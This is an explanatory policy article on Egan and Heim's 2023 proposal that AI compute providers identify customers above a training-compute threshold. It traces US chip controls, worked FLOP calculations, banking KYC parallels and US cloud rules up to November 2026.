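# Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal for know-your-customer checks by AI compute providers

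## The gap in US chip controls in 2023

Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published the policy paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* on 20 October 2023. They proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers before they use enough of it to train a frontier AI model, a highly capable general-purpose model that could have dangerous capabilities. The companies would also have to report high-risk customers to the government. Banks have long had a similar duty, known as know-your-customer, or KYC.

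### Compute and how companies rent it

Compute is the computing power, and the hardware that supplies it, that developers use to train AI models and then to run them. The basic unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip is, and the total FLOP in a training run measures how big the run was. Speed multiplied by time gives the total. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second gets through 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, and 10,000 of them working flat out for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10^25. (Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so real totals come out lower.)

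Egan and Heim say that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and they cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost $50 million to train. Building and maintaining hardware on that scale is impractical for most developers, so they rent it. Even OpenAI used another company's hardware. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, writes in *Governing AI* (2023) that OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips.

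US regulations call this kind of rental "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). The customer gets processing, storage and networking and installs its own software, while the provider usually maintains the machines. Egan and Heim use "compute provider" for any company that gives others access to computing power. These companies generally bill by the hour for each chip, so they already know roughly how much compute each customer has used, even when they can't see what the customer is computing.

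### What the 2022 controls left out

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Under this rule companies needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. According to *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a summary by the law firm Covington, one test was whether a chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This test is sensible because a large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another.

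The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision of the first rule, it argued that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

The controls applied to the chip as a physical object. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a two-part analysis from May and June 2023 by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security, explains what this meant for cloud computing. BIS held that renting out computing capacity is a service, and the export regulations cover only goods, software and technology. It also regarded the customer, not the cloud company, as the exporter. A Chinese cloud company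 such as Alibaba could therefore lawfully buy controlled chips for a data centre in Virginia, since the chips never left the United States, and the chip controls didn't stop it from renting them to a firm in Beijing.

One partial exception was a rule, in force since January 2021, that barred Americans anywhere from supporting foreign military intelligence or work on weapons of mass destruction, including by providing cloud services. In December 2022 Congress let BIS extend the rule to foreign military, security and intelligence services in general, but BIS had not done so by June 2023. The rule applied only to people who knew whom they were helping, and CSET found that cloud providers were not required to learn their customers' identity or location. Providers had little legal reason to ask, because they would be liable only if BIS later discovered that they had known.

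BIS tightened the chip controls on 17 October 2023, three days before the paper came out, but again did not restrict renting access to chips. It asked for comments on possible rules for infrastructure as a service (IaaS), as Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) noted.

It is hard to say how much Chinese organisations were using the gap in 2023. CSET cited a media report that one problematic actor had accessed controlled chips through a cloud provider, but the report did not establish that the provider was outside China. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a firmer example, describing how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon. The legal gap was clear in 2023, but its practical importance rested mostly on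 a forecast that renting would become more attractive the further Chinese chips fell behind.

### The case for a ban and the case against it

In July 2023 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives introduced a bill to forbid these rentals, the CLOUD AI Act, which Akin Gump's *House Members Introduce Bipartisan CLOUD AI Act* (2023) lists as H.R. 4683. The sponsors argued that China was getting around the export controls by remotely using chips it could no longer buy, according to the Office of Rep. Rich McCormick's *Congressman McCormick Bans China Exploiting American AI* (2023). The bill would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to prohibit Americans and US subsidiaries from supporting remote use of the controlled chips by any entity located in China or Macau, according to AGORA's copy of the *Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial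 Intelligence Act*. Congress never passed it.

Egan and Heim thought that the US government could control rented chips more closely than sold ones. Once a chip has left the country, the government cannot recall it or decide what it computes. A few chips in China would make no strategic difference, but a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster that the government cannot see. A rented chip stays in the provider's building, and the provider meters its use and can cut the customer off at any moment. The government can therefore target the heaviest users and change the rules as conditions change. They therefore recommended a much narrower restriction than the House bill. Companies on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence, would also need a licence to rent compute above the scheme's threshold, while other Chinese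 customers could go on renting.

Their second argument was that a ban would cost US cloud companies and chip makers business, while China developed its own chips or rented computing power elsewhere. CSET had reached a similar view on legal grounds. No other country had an equivalent of the US rules on what its nationals may support abroad, so a French cloud company with a data centre in Indonesia could serve Chinese customers as long as no American took part in the sale. Foreign providers might therefore take Americans off their China sales teams. This shift to foreign providers was not certain, though.

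Foreign providers also relied on US-designed chips, and Egan and Heim note that the US government could threaten to withhold these chips from countries and companies that would not cooperate.

Supporters of a ban have a good reply to the first argument. A provider can switch off a customer's access, but it cannot take back a model the customer has already trained. The model's weights are a file of numbers, and Smith wrote that it was "currently trivial to move model weights across borders". Targeted control therefore depends on identifying the wrong customers in time, whereas a ban on everyone in China does not. Identifying them is very hard in China because, under the policy of military-civil fusion, the armed forces draw on civilian technology. Even CSET, which advised against a general ban, conceded that it is nearly impossible to be sure that any Chinese entity is purely commercial.

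Small rentals can matter too. In a comment to BIS that December, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), Heim and Egan acknowledged that Chinese developers might run smaller jobs on US clouds to free their own chips for training. They suggested that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much compute each region rented.

Their best answer on timing is in the same comment. They argued that existing models had not yet shown security risks that would justify strong restrictions, and that US developers would probably reach the next generation first. The government would then learn of any danger before China had such a model and could close off access quickly. This argument depends on the US having a long enough lead and on its government acting fast enough, and not everyone still accepts it. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates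 Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, concludes that if policymakers keep restricting China's access to frontier AI, they will eventually need some restriction on the cloud.

But both policies need customer checks. A provider cannot refuse customers in China without knowing which customers are there, and CSET expected cloud controls to be largely ineffective until providers were required to find out. This seems the strongest part of the paper's case, because it holds whichever side is right about the ban.

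### What banks' experience suggested

In US banking, KYC rests on the Bank Secrecy Act and later amendments, including the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. A bank must identify its customers, assess the risk each one poses and examine high-risk customers more closely. It must also identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even through other companies. It must then monitor the account and report suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, enforces these duties.

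From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim concluded from this that a regulator of compute providers should be willing from the start to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations.

The 1985 penalty also made customers more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and customers who knew the figure began to split their money across several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. Others hid behind shell companies, which is why FinCEN had written a rule, due to start in January 2024, that would make companies disclose who controls them. A developer could similarly avoid a compute threshold by dividing a large project into pieces that each stay under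 it, or by renting from several providers at once.

Egan and Heim cited an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They put FinCEN's budget for 2024 at $229 million. The industry figures cover far more than identity checks and come from a sector that serves almost every adult and business, so they are a poor guide to what a compute scheme would cost. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be cheap because it would reach only a few customers of a few large providers. But they acknowledged that compute had no equivalent of the institutions governments had spent decades building to police money laundering.

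### Earlier proposals

The idea of checking cloud customers predated Egan and Heim's proposal. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office that term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). The order was aimed at hackers who rented US servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could obtain the records. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of every foreign account holder and keep records such as name, address, national identification number, means of payment and internet addresses. The order had no compute threshold and covered even free trials, so a student abroad with one small server would have faced the same basic check as an AI laboratory. It did not cover American customers. In March 2023 the Biden administration was still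 promising to carry out the order.

Microsoft brought the idea to AI in May 2023, when Smith proposed "KY3C", short for know your cloud, your customer and your content. Developers of powerful models would use only licensed data centres, cloud operators would identify customers in sensitive cases, and the public would be able to tell when AI had made a video or recording. He also raised the possibility of operators reporting any use of compute large enough to suggest a big training run. He considered compute an imperfect guide to what a model can do and hoped to replace it soon with a test of capabilities. A submission published by GovAI (2023), Heim's institute, had also called for compute providers to carry out KYC checks for very large amounts of AI compute.

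Egan and Heim turned these suggestions into a design for a regulator. They based the threshold for full checks on total FLOP, so that ordinary cloud customers would never face them, and they included American customers because a dangerous model is a safety problem wherever its developer lives. They also tied the checks to the Entity List and proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme. The 2021 order could supply part of the legal authority, with light checks for all the accounts it covered and thorough ones above the threshold. They thought the president would probably have to issue a new order to cover companies that train models on their own hardware.

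## How the proposed scheme would work

Under the scheme, a compute provider would track the total FLOP each customer used. Once a customer's total reached a threshold, the provider could keep serving them only if it had established who they were, who owned them and what they wanted the compute for. Customers below the threshold would notice little or no change.

### Where the threshold would sit

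Egan and Heim suggest initially setting the threshold for checks at about the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, though they give no figure in FLOP. At the time, this threshold would have covered only a handful of models. Providers whose chips could not supply that much compute would have no duties under the scheme.

Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They might have to lower it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and a dangerous model could eventually be trained with less than the threshold amount. They might also raise it if new regulation or better defences made a given capability less of a threat. Egan and Heim expected the compute used in the largest training runs to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so after two years those runs would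 use 4 to 16 times as much compute as an unchanged threshold.

This makes the review harder than it sounds. If the government keeps lowering the threshold to track a fixed level of capability as it takes less compute to reach, the scheme will cover more customers every year and stop being the light burden that its designers promised. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research centre that Heim co-wrote, recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead. That keeps the numbers manageable, but a model that justified checks in one year may not trigger them a few years later, even if it is no less dangerous.

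### When the checks begin

In most cases the provider would know from the start that a customer was going to exceed the compute threshold. A customer who wants thousands of scarce chips in one connected cluster has to ask in advance, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, so the provider could do the checks before signing the contract.

For customers whose needs grow over time, Egan and Heim propose warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would then start the checks, and would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing them. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or at least as much.

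### A worked example

If a company rented 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, the provider's bill would show 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours. Ninety days is realistic, since GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

To convert this into FLOP, the provider needs the chip's speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for the H100. An hour at that speed comes to about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP, and the whole rental to 7.7 × 10^25.

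Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of a chip's peak speed, a share known as utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the three-month rental yields 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

As a stand-in for the missing threshold, one can take an outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, puts it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the estimate low-precision. With a threshold of 2 × 10^25, the customer would reach each stage on these days:

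| Utilisation | FLOP after 90 days | 50% warning | 80% warning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (peak speed) | 7.7 × 10^25 | day 12 | day 19 | day 24 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | day 30 | day 47 | day 59 |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10^25 | day 59 | never | never |

The same order crosses the threshold on day 24, on day 59 or not at all, depending on a number that isn't on the customer's bill. Egan and Heim say that the provider can easily work out a customer's total FLOP from chip-hours, but this is true only once the government has specified how to count FLOP.

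*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and six colleagues, describes two ways a provider could estimate how much compute a customer has used. A "theoretical" estimate multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed utilisation rate, which the provider can do from billing records. An "empirical" estimate uses hardware measurements, such as how busy each chip's cores were. The empirical estimate is more accurate, but the provider has to collect the measurements and explain in its terms of service how it uses them.

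The European Commission lets developers estimate compute theoretically, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average utilisation, and expects the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. The EU puts this duty on the developer, who knows the utilisation. A cloud company that has only the bill doesn't know it, and the first two rows of the table differ by a factor of 2.5. The peak speed is also ambiguous. According to Erben and colleagues, chips like the H100 typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the customer chooses which to use.

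Counting compute as if chips always ran at peak speed is probably good enough for an identity check. If the government specifies the fastest number format, nobody can stay below the threshold by using a low estimate, though some customers will have to provide their documents a few weeks early. This method is harder to defend where providing the service above the threshold is illegal without a licence.

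Another difficulty is that developers also use compute to test and refine designs before the final training run. Egan and Heim note that the total could be two to four times what the training itself uses. Epoch AI's figures for training compute cover only the final run. In the example, at 40% utilisation, the final run might get only 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of the 3.1 × 10^25 rented, which is less than GPT-4's got. A threshold based on GPT-4's final run but applied to all the compute a customer rents would therefore cover projects whose final runs were only a quarter to half the size of GPT-4's.

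Egan and Heim do not say over what period the provider should add up the FLOP. A company serving a finished model to users on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization would pass 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 19 months without training anything. Egan and Heim leave the regulation of such use for later work, so a real rule would need either a time limit or a separate count for each project. The 2024 follow-up recommends recording how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, which would help distinguish slow accumulation from a big training run.

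### What the provider would have to find out

Egan and Heim list possible checks, adapted from banking and open to consultation with the industry. The provider would collect the customer company's name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number and governing documents such as its articles of association. It would also collect the names of the company's directors, senior managers and board members.

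Key staff and beneficial owners would have to give their full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. The paper refers to FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it, directly or indirectly. The provider would then check the answers against government registers at home and abroad. Most of this information should be easy to get, since companies already need the same documents to open a bank account.

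The customer would also have to describe broadly what the compute was for, and the provider would look into any subletting. The provider would then keep watching for changes, such as a customer buying far more compute than the stated project needed, or claiming to run a finished model while its usage looked like training. The provider would record each decision to grant or refuse service above the threshold.

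### Which customers the provider would report

The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report any customer who matched one. Some of the suggested signs are simple to check, such as whether a customer is on the US sanctions list or the Entity List. Another simple check is whether the customer is based in a country that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards on money laundering, classes as high-risk. In August 2023 those countries were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

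Some warning signs call for judgement. One is strong links to a "country of concern", which might include owners based there, board members with ties to it, a director who currently holds a post at a research institution there, customer internet addresses in the country, or large flows of data to and from it. Another is money of unclear origin, and a customer who could not explain it might lose access. The last is a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

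The last sign is unrelated to foreign rivals, and a respectable American laboratory would match it whenever it attempted a big jump in scale. This seems intentional, because Egan and Heim wanted the government to have early warning of sudden advances. The signs about foreign ties are more troublesome. Read literally, they could cover an American start-up with one director who also holds a post at a Chinese university. A report would not by itself end the service, so a mistaken report would harm the customer less than a mistaken refusal, but a flood of such reports would be of little use to a small government office.

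The proposed licence for companies on the Entity List is a separate measure. BIS would write it into the export regulations, and providers would use the customer checks to identify the companies it applied to. Egan and Heim preferred to use the checks to learn how other Chinese customers were using US compute, and to add restrictions if the reports showed a danger. The government could also attach other rules to the checks. For instance, if it made compulsory the safety promises that leading AI companies had given the White House, providers could ask for proof of cybersecurity before granting access.

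### What a provider can see without looking inside

The scheme would not let providers read customers' code or data. Egan and Heim thought that demanding such access would provoke the industry and drive business away, and they cited the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as a warning. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware features to make it impossible for the provider to see the customer's data.

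A provider can still learn a good deal about a customer's workload without seeing inside it. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts this information by how hard it is to fake, drawing on companies' privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. Names, addresses and internet locations are fairly easy to falsify. The type of chips and the hours of use are nearly impossible to falsify, because the provider controls the hardware and bills for it. Providers also already record power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some record how heavily each chip is used. A customer could disguise these patterns to some extent, but doing so would probably reduce performance.

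A provider can often guess the kind of work from such records. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast internal network suggest a large training run, as does steady use over weeks with little outside traffic. A model that serves the public, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users. Researchers have trained software to make these distinctions, and in one test on more than 3,000 jobs it distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy.

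Heim and his co-authors doubted that this result would hold in commercial data centres. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could get an innocent customer reported to a regulator. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a newer classifier that separates training from other work using only physical readings from the chips, and tests it against operators who try to deceive it.

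The scheme is much better at establishing who is using a lot of compute than why, because none of these methods reveals what a model is for. Egan and Heim admit that a provider can record a customer's stated purpose but will find it difficult to verify. A company training a chemistry model and one training a general-purpose model may place the same order and leave similar traces. Egan and Heim hoped for techniques that would let customers prove facts about their training without disclosing anything else, but in 2023 these were still research ideas.

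### Split orders and shell companies

A threshold gives some customers a reason to stay under it, as the banks' $10,000 limit did. Egan and Heim expect a provider to notice if one customer opens several accounts with it to do this, because cloud companies already look for people who use multiple accounts to evade their terms of service.

Orders spread over several providers are harder to detect because each provider sees only its own share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the main limitation of monitoring by providers, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that detection will be difficult unless providers share information.

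US antitrust law is an obstacle to this exchange because it may restrict what competitors can tell each other, and a list of who buys how much from whom is commercially valuable. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to work out guidance with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce that law. Congress could also protect the exchange by statute. They had a precedent from 2014, when the two enforcers said in a joint statement that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

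Egan and Heim also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries two lists share while keeping the rest secret. In one common version, each company scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key, and the other company scrambles them again with its own. The order in which the keys are applied doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists has the same final code on each, and the companies learn nothing about each other's remaining customers.

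But this matching works only if both companies hold the same identifiers. A customer that has split an order between providers may be below the threshold at each of them, and then none will have asked who owns it. Egan and Heim don't address this. Their proposed light checks on smaller customers would supply some details, but the 2021 order they wanted to base these checks on covered only foreigners. For the matching to succeed, providers would probably have to start collecting owners' names well below the threshold, perhaps at the first warning, and the scheme would then cover more customers than the paper envisaged.

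Shell companies complicate these checks at any level of compute use. Egan and Heim were relying on FinCEN's rule that companies disclose who controls them to address this. In August 2026, however, the Treasury permanently removed that requirement for American companies and owners and said it would delete the information they had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, and even they need not name American owners. A compute provider could still demand the information as a condition of service, but it would have no federal register to check an American shell company's answer against.

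Egan and Heim proposed that a government team make its own inquiries and spot checks, which would be practical as long as only a few customers used enough compute to cross the scheme's threshold. They also suggested that providers apply enhanced due diligence, the closer examination that banks give to high-risk customers, to any project about to cross it. In finance, this can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer or its owners, according to the follow-up paper. Such a report would be too expensive for ordinary cloud accounts but would cost little compared with an order worth tens of millions of dollars.

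### Who would enforce it

The new unit in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the industry, run the scheme and punish violations. It would draw on expertise from BIS, FinCEN and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and consult the Defense and State Departments.

A new regulator's greatest handicap would be knowing far less about cloud companies' systems than the companies do. Egan and Heim ask how officials would notice that a provider was doing the checks badly. Relying on the companies for advice could leave the regulator serving their interests, so Egan and Heim recommend bringing in independent researchers and learning from governments with more experience of AI regulation, such as the EU.

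Egan and Heim also propose paying whistleblowers, an idea borrowed from finance. In December 2022, Congress increased the rewards for tips about money laundering, and a similar offer might persuade a cloud company's employees to report violations that no outsider could see. Providers that deliberately broke the rules would face substantial penalties, while the unit would coach those that were struggling to comply. The unit could also order a provider to pause or end service to a customer who had violated the scheme. If the checks revealed that a customer was doing military or intelligence work against US interests, BIS could then impose export controls on the service itself.

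### Bringing in other countries

American rules alone would have covered much of the market in 2023, but Egan and Heim feared that over time these rules would push customers who valued privacy towards countries with weaker ones. They therefore wanted the State Department to seek matching schemes abroad, starting with places that have many data centres. Obvious candidates were Europe, which had about a quarter of the world's total, and Japan, which had supercomputers. A European scheme would also need to reach beyond its borders. Erben and colleagues point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need either the cooperation of countries such as the United States or a way to enforce its law there.

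In the longer term, Egan and Heim proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989. Member countries write its 40 recommendations, which include customer checks, into their own laws. The FATF also publishes a list of countries with poor safeguards and calls on its members to treat customers from those countries with extra caution. A body for compute could similarly set common standards and circulate warnings about risky customers.

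The FATF's list influences governments because few countries can do without foreign banks. The nearest equivalent for compute is the threat to withhold US-designed chips. Egan and Heim preferred to start with diplomacy because they thought the scheme would work best if other governments took part willingly.

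## What US rules adopted, from October 2023 to November 2026

On 30 October 2023, ten days after the paper came out, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. The report would have to identify the customer. Foreign companies that resold US cloud services would have to give the same information to their American supplier.

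The order also set a definition of the models covered, to apply until the department wrote its own. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It also had to take place in a single data centre, on a cluster with fast internal networking and a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. A customer who rented 20,000 H100s for five months at 40% utilisation would also pass 10^26 operations, but the cloud company would not have had to report the training because the cluster was only a fifth of the required size.

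The order set a threshold based on total compute and required cloud companies to report to the government, as Egan and Heim had wanted. But the threshold was much higher than the one they proposed, and the cloud companies' reports covered only foreign customers. The government would learn about American models from their developers, because another part of the order required companies to report their own largest training runs and clusters.

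The paper probably did not cause any of this, given the dates. An order of that length takes months to draft, and its cloud provisions extended Executive Order 13984, the 2021 order on foreign hackers.

In December 2023, Heim and Egan commented on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) October chip rule, which was open for comment until 18 December. They opposed strong restrictions for the time being and asked for regional figures on rented compute. The draft rule that followed in January 2024 would have required each cloud company to describe its foreign customers and count its accounts. This was some of what they had asked for, but it would not have shown how much compute anyone was using.

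### The January 2024 draft rule

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), published on 29 January, combined two schemes. The first would carry out the 2021 order by requiring every US provider of infrastructure as a service to check the identity of its foreign customers, however little they rented. The second would carry out the 2023 order by requiring providers to report foreign customers' large training runs.

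Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect a name, an address, payment details, an email address and a telephone number. It would also record the IP addresses the customer used and the time of each access. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, using the same 25% test that Egan and Heim had borrowed from banking. The provider would verify this information, recheck it periodically and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. Every year it would certify to the department that its checks were working and disclose how many accounts it had failed to verify.

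US providers would also have to ensure that each of their foreign resellers had its own programme of identity checks. If a provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its problems, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. Egan and Heim had asked providers to look into subletting by large customers but had not proposed anything this strict.

In other respects the draft was nearly the opposite of what the paper proposed. Like the 2021 order, it covered a foreigner with one small server but not an American start-up training the world's largest model. The rule still affected Americans, because a provider could exempt a customer only after establishing that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. It would therefore have to ask every new customer for some proof.

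The draft also did not say how large a training run would have to be before a provider had to report it. It left the technical conditions to "interpretive rules" that the department would publish later.

Critics objected that the checks would be costly, might drive away foreign business and would involve surveillance. The cost objection is strong for small accounts, which bring in too little money to pay for much checking. The department responded by offering to exempt providers from the identity checks if they had an approved programme for detecting abuse. It would look favourably on companies that helped the police or joined a consortium for sharing information about threats. Exempt companies would still have to report large training runs. Egan and Heim had instead proposed checks only above a high threshold, which seems better suited to AI but would be useless against hackers, who need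 only a cheap server. Much of the trouble with the draft came from using one set of checks for both AI and hacking.

The worry about losing foreign business was also reasonable. The rule covered services that Americans owned or that ran on US soil, so a customer could avoid it by renting from a foreign company's data centre abroad. This is easy for someone who needs a web server but much harder for someone who needs thousands of connected chips. US companies would therefore have lost fewer customers if the rule had set a high threshold.

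The draft rule would have left customer records with the providers and required them to restrict access, for instance by encrypting the records. But one of its stated purposes was to make it easier for law enforcement to request those records. A foreign journalist who rented a server under a pseudonym would have had good reason to object to the rule despite these safeguards. Surveillance of individuals would hardly be a concern under the paper's threshold, because private individuals do not rent tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing.

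### Shenzhen University and the Remote Access Security Act

In August 2024, Reuters reported on public tender documents in which Chinese organisations sought access to restricted American chips through the cloud. Shenzhen University had bought its Amazon account through a Chinese intermediary for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), which the export rules did not forbid.

At $2 per chip-hour, a low price for the time, the university's $28,000 would have bought 14,000 hours on an H100. Even at peak speed, that is only 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/400 of the compute used to train GPT-4, so Amazon would never have checked the university under the paper's scheme. Under the January draft, the intermediary would have had to identify its customer, and Amazon would have had to make sure that it did. Neither scheme would have made the rental illegal, so Amazon could have kept serving the university even after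 learning who it was.

Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 export control law to cover remote use of controlled items over a network. This would give BIS clear authority to require licences for cloud access. The House passed the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress, and the House passed a new version in January 2026. Unlike the CLOUD AI Act of 2023, the bill would let BIS decide which rentals to restrict. It would not itself require cloud companies to check their customers.

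### A warning to cloud companies in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The rule also controlled the export of some model weights for the first time. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. This affected cloud companies because a customer who trains such a model on rented chips can easily send the weights abroad.

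BIS therefore added a "red flag" for exporters to its existing know-your-customer guidance. This applied when a cloud company helped train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was outside the United States and 18 allied countries. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Otherwise, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), it risked aiding an export violation.

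Of the US measures in this period, this warning came closest to the paper's idea that a cloud company should do more once a customer's training run is big enough. But it called for much less information than the paper did. The company had to know where the customer had its headquarters and whether the model would leave the country, but it did not have to collect directors' names, sources of money or a description of the project. Like the two earlier measures, the warning did not apply to American customers.

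On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. This removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports, but the order he had signed in 2021 still called for identity checks on foreign customers. The Commerce Department did not turn its draft rule into law. AGORA, which keeps a copy of the draft, lists it as proposed and not enacted.

BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS promised a replacement, but the old rule, including its warning to cloud companies, remained in the regulations unenforced for the next 18 months.

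### Customer checks inside China

The words "Know Your Customer" next appeared in a rule that relaxed the chip controls. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, if the seller met a list of conditions.

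One condition was that the buyer use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Unauthorised parties include anyone that BIS's end-user controls prohibit, such as companies on the Entity List. The application had to describe the procedures and list any remote users who were in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose ultimate parent company was in one of them.

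The US government adopted a KYC duty for compute, but put it on data centres in China. Egan and Heim had wanted American cloud companies to do the checking because the US government could inspect and fine them. A US regulator has much less power over a Chinese data centre, beyond stopping future shipments. This rule put no such duty on American companies that rented the same chips to the same customers.

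The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was elsewhere. This had been the rule since November 2023. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) noted that data centres that might already have received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them for the time being. The guidance covered only companies that received chips, so a Chinese company could still rent them from a Malaysian data centre that had bought them lawfully.

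### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS issued a rule against those rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, the bureau did not write the rule itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the government's term for AI under a recent executive order.) Egan and Heim had imagined a specialist unit in the Commerce Department working out the rules with industry. This rule took effect before the public could comment on it, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

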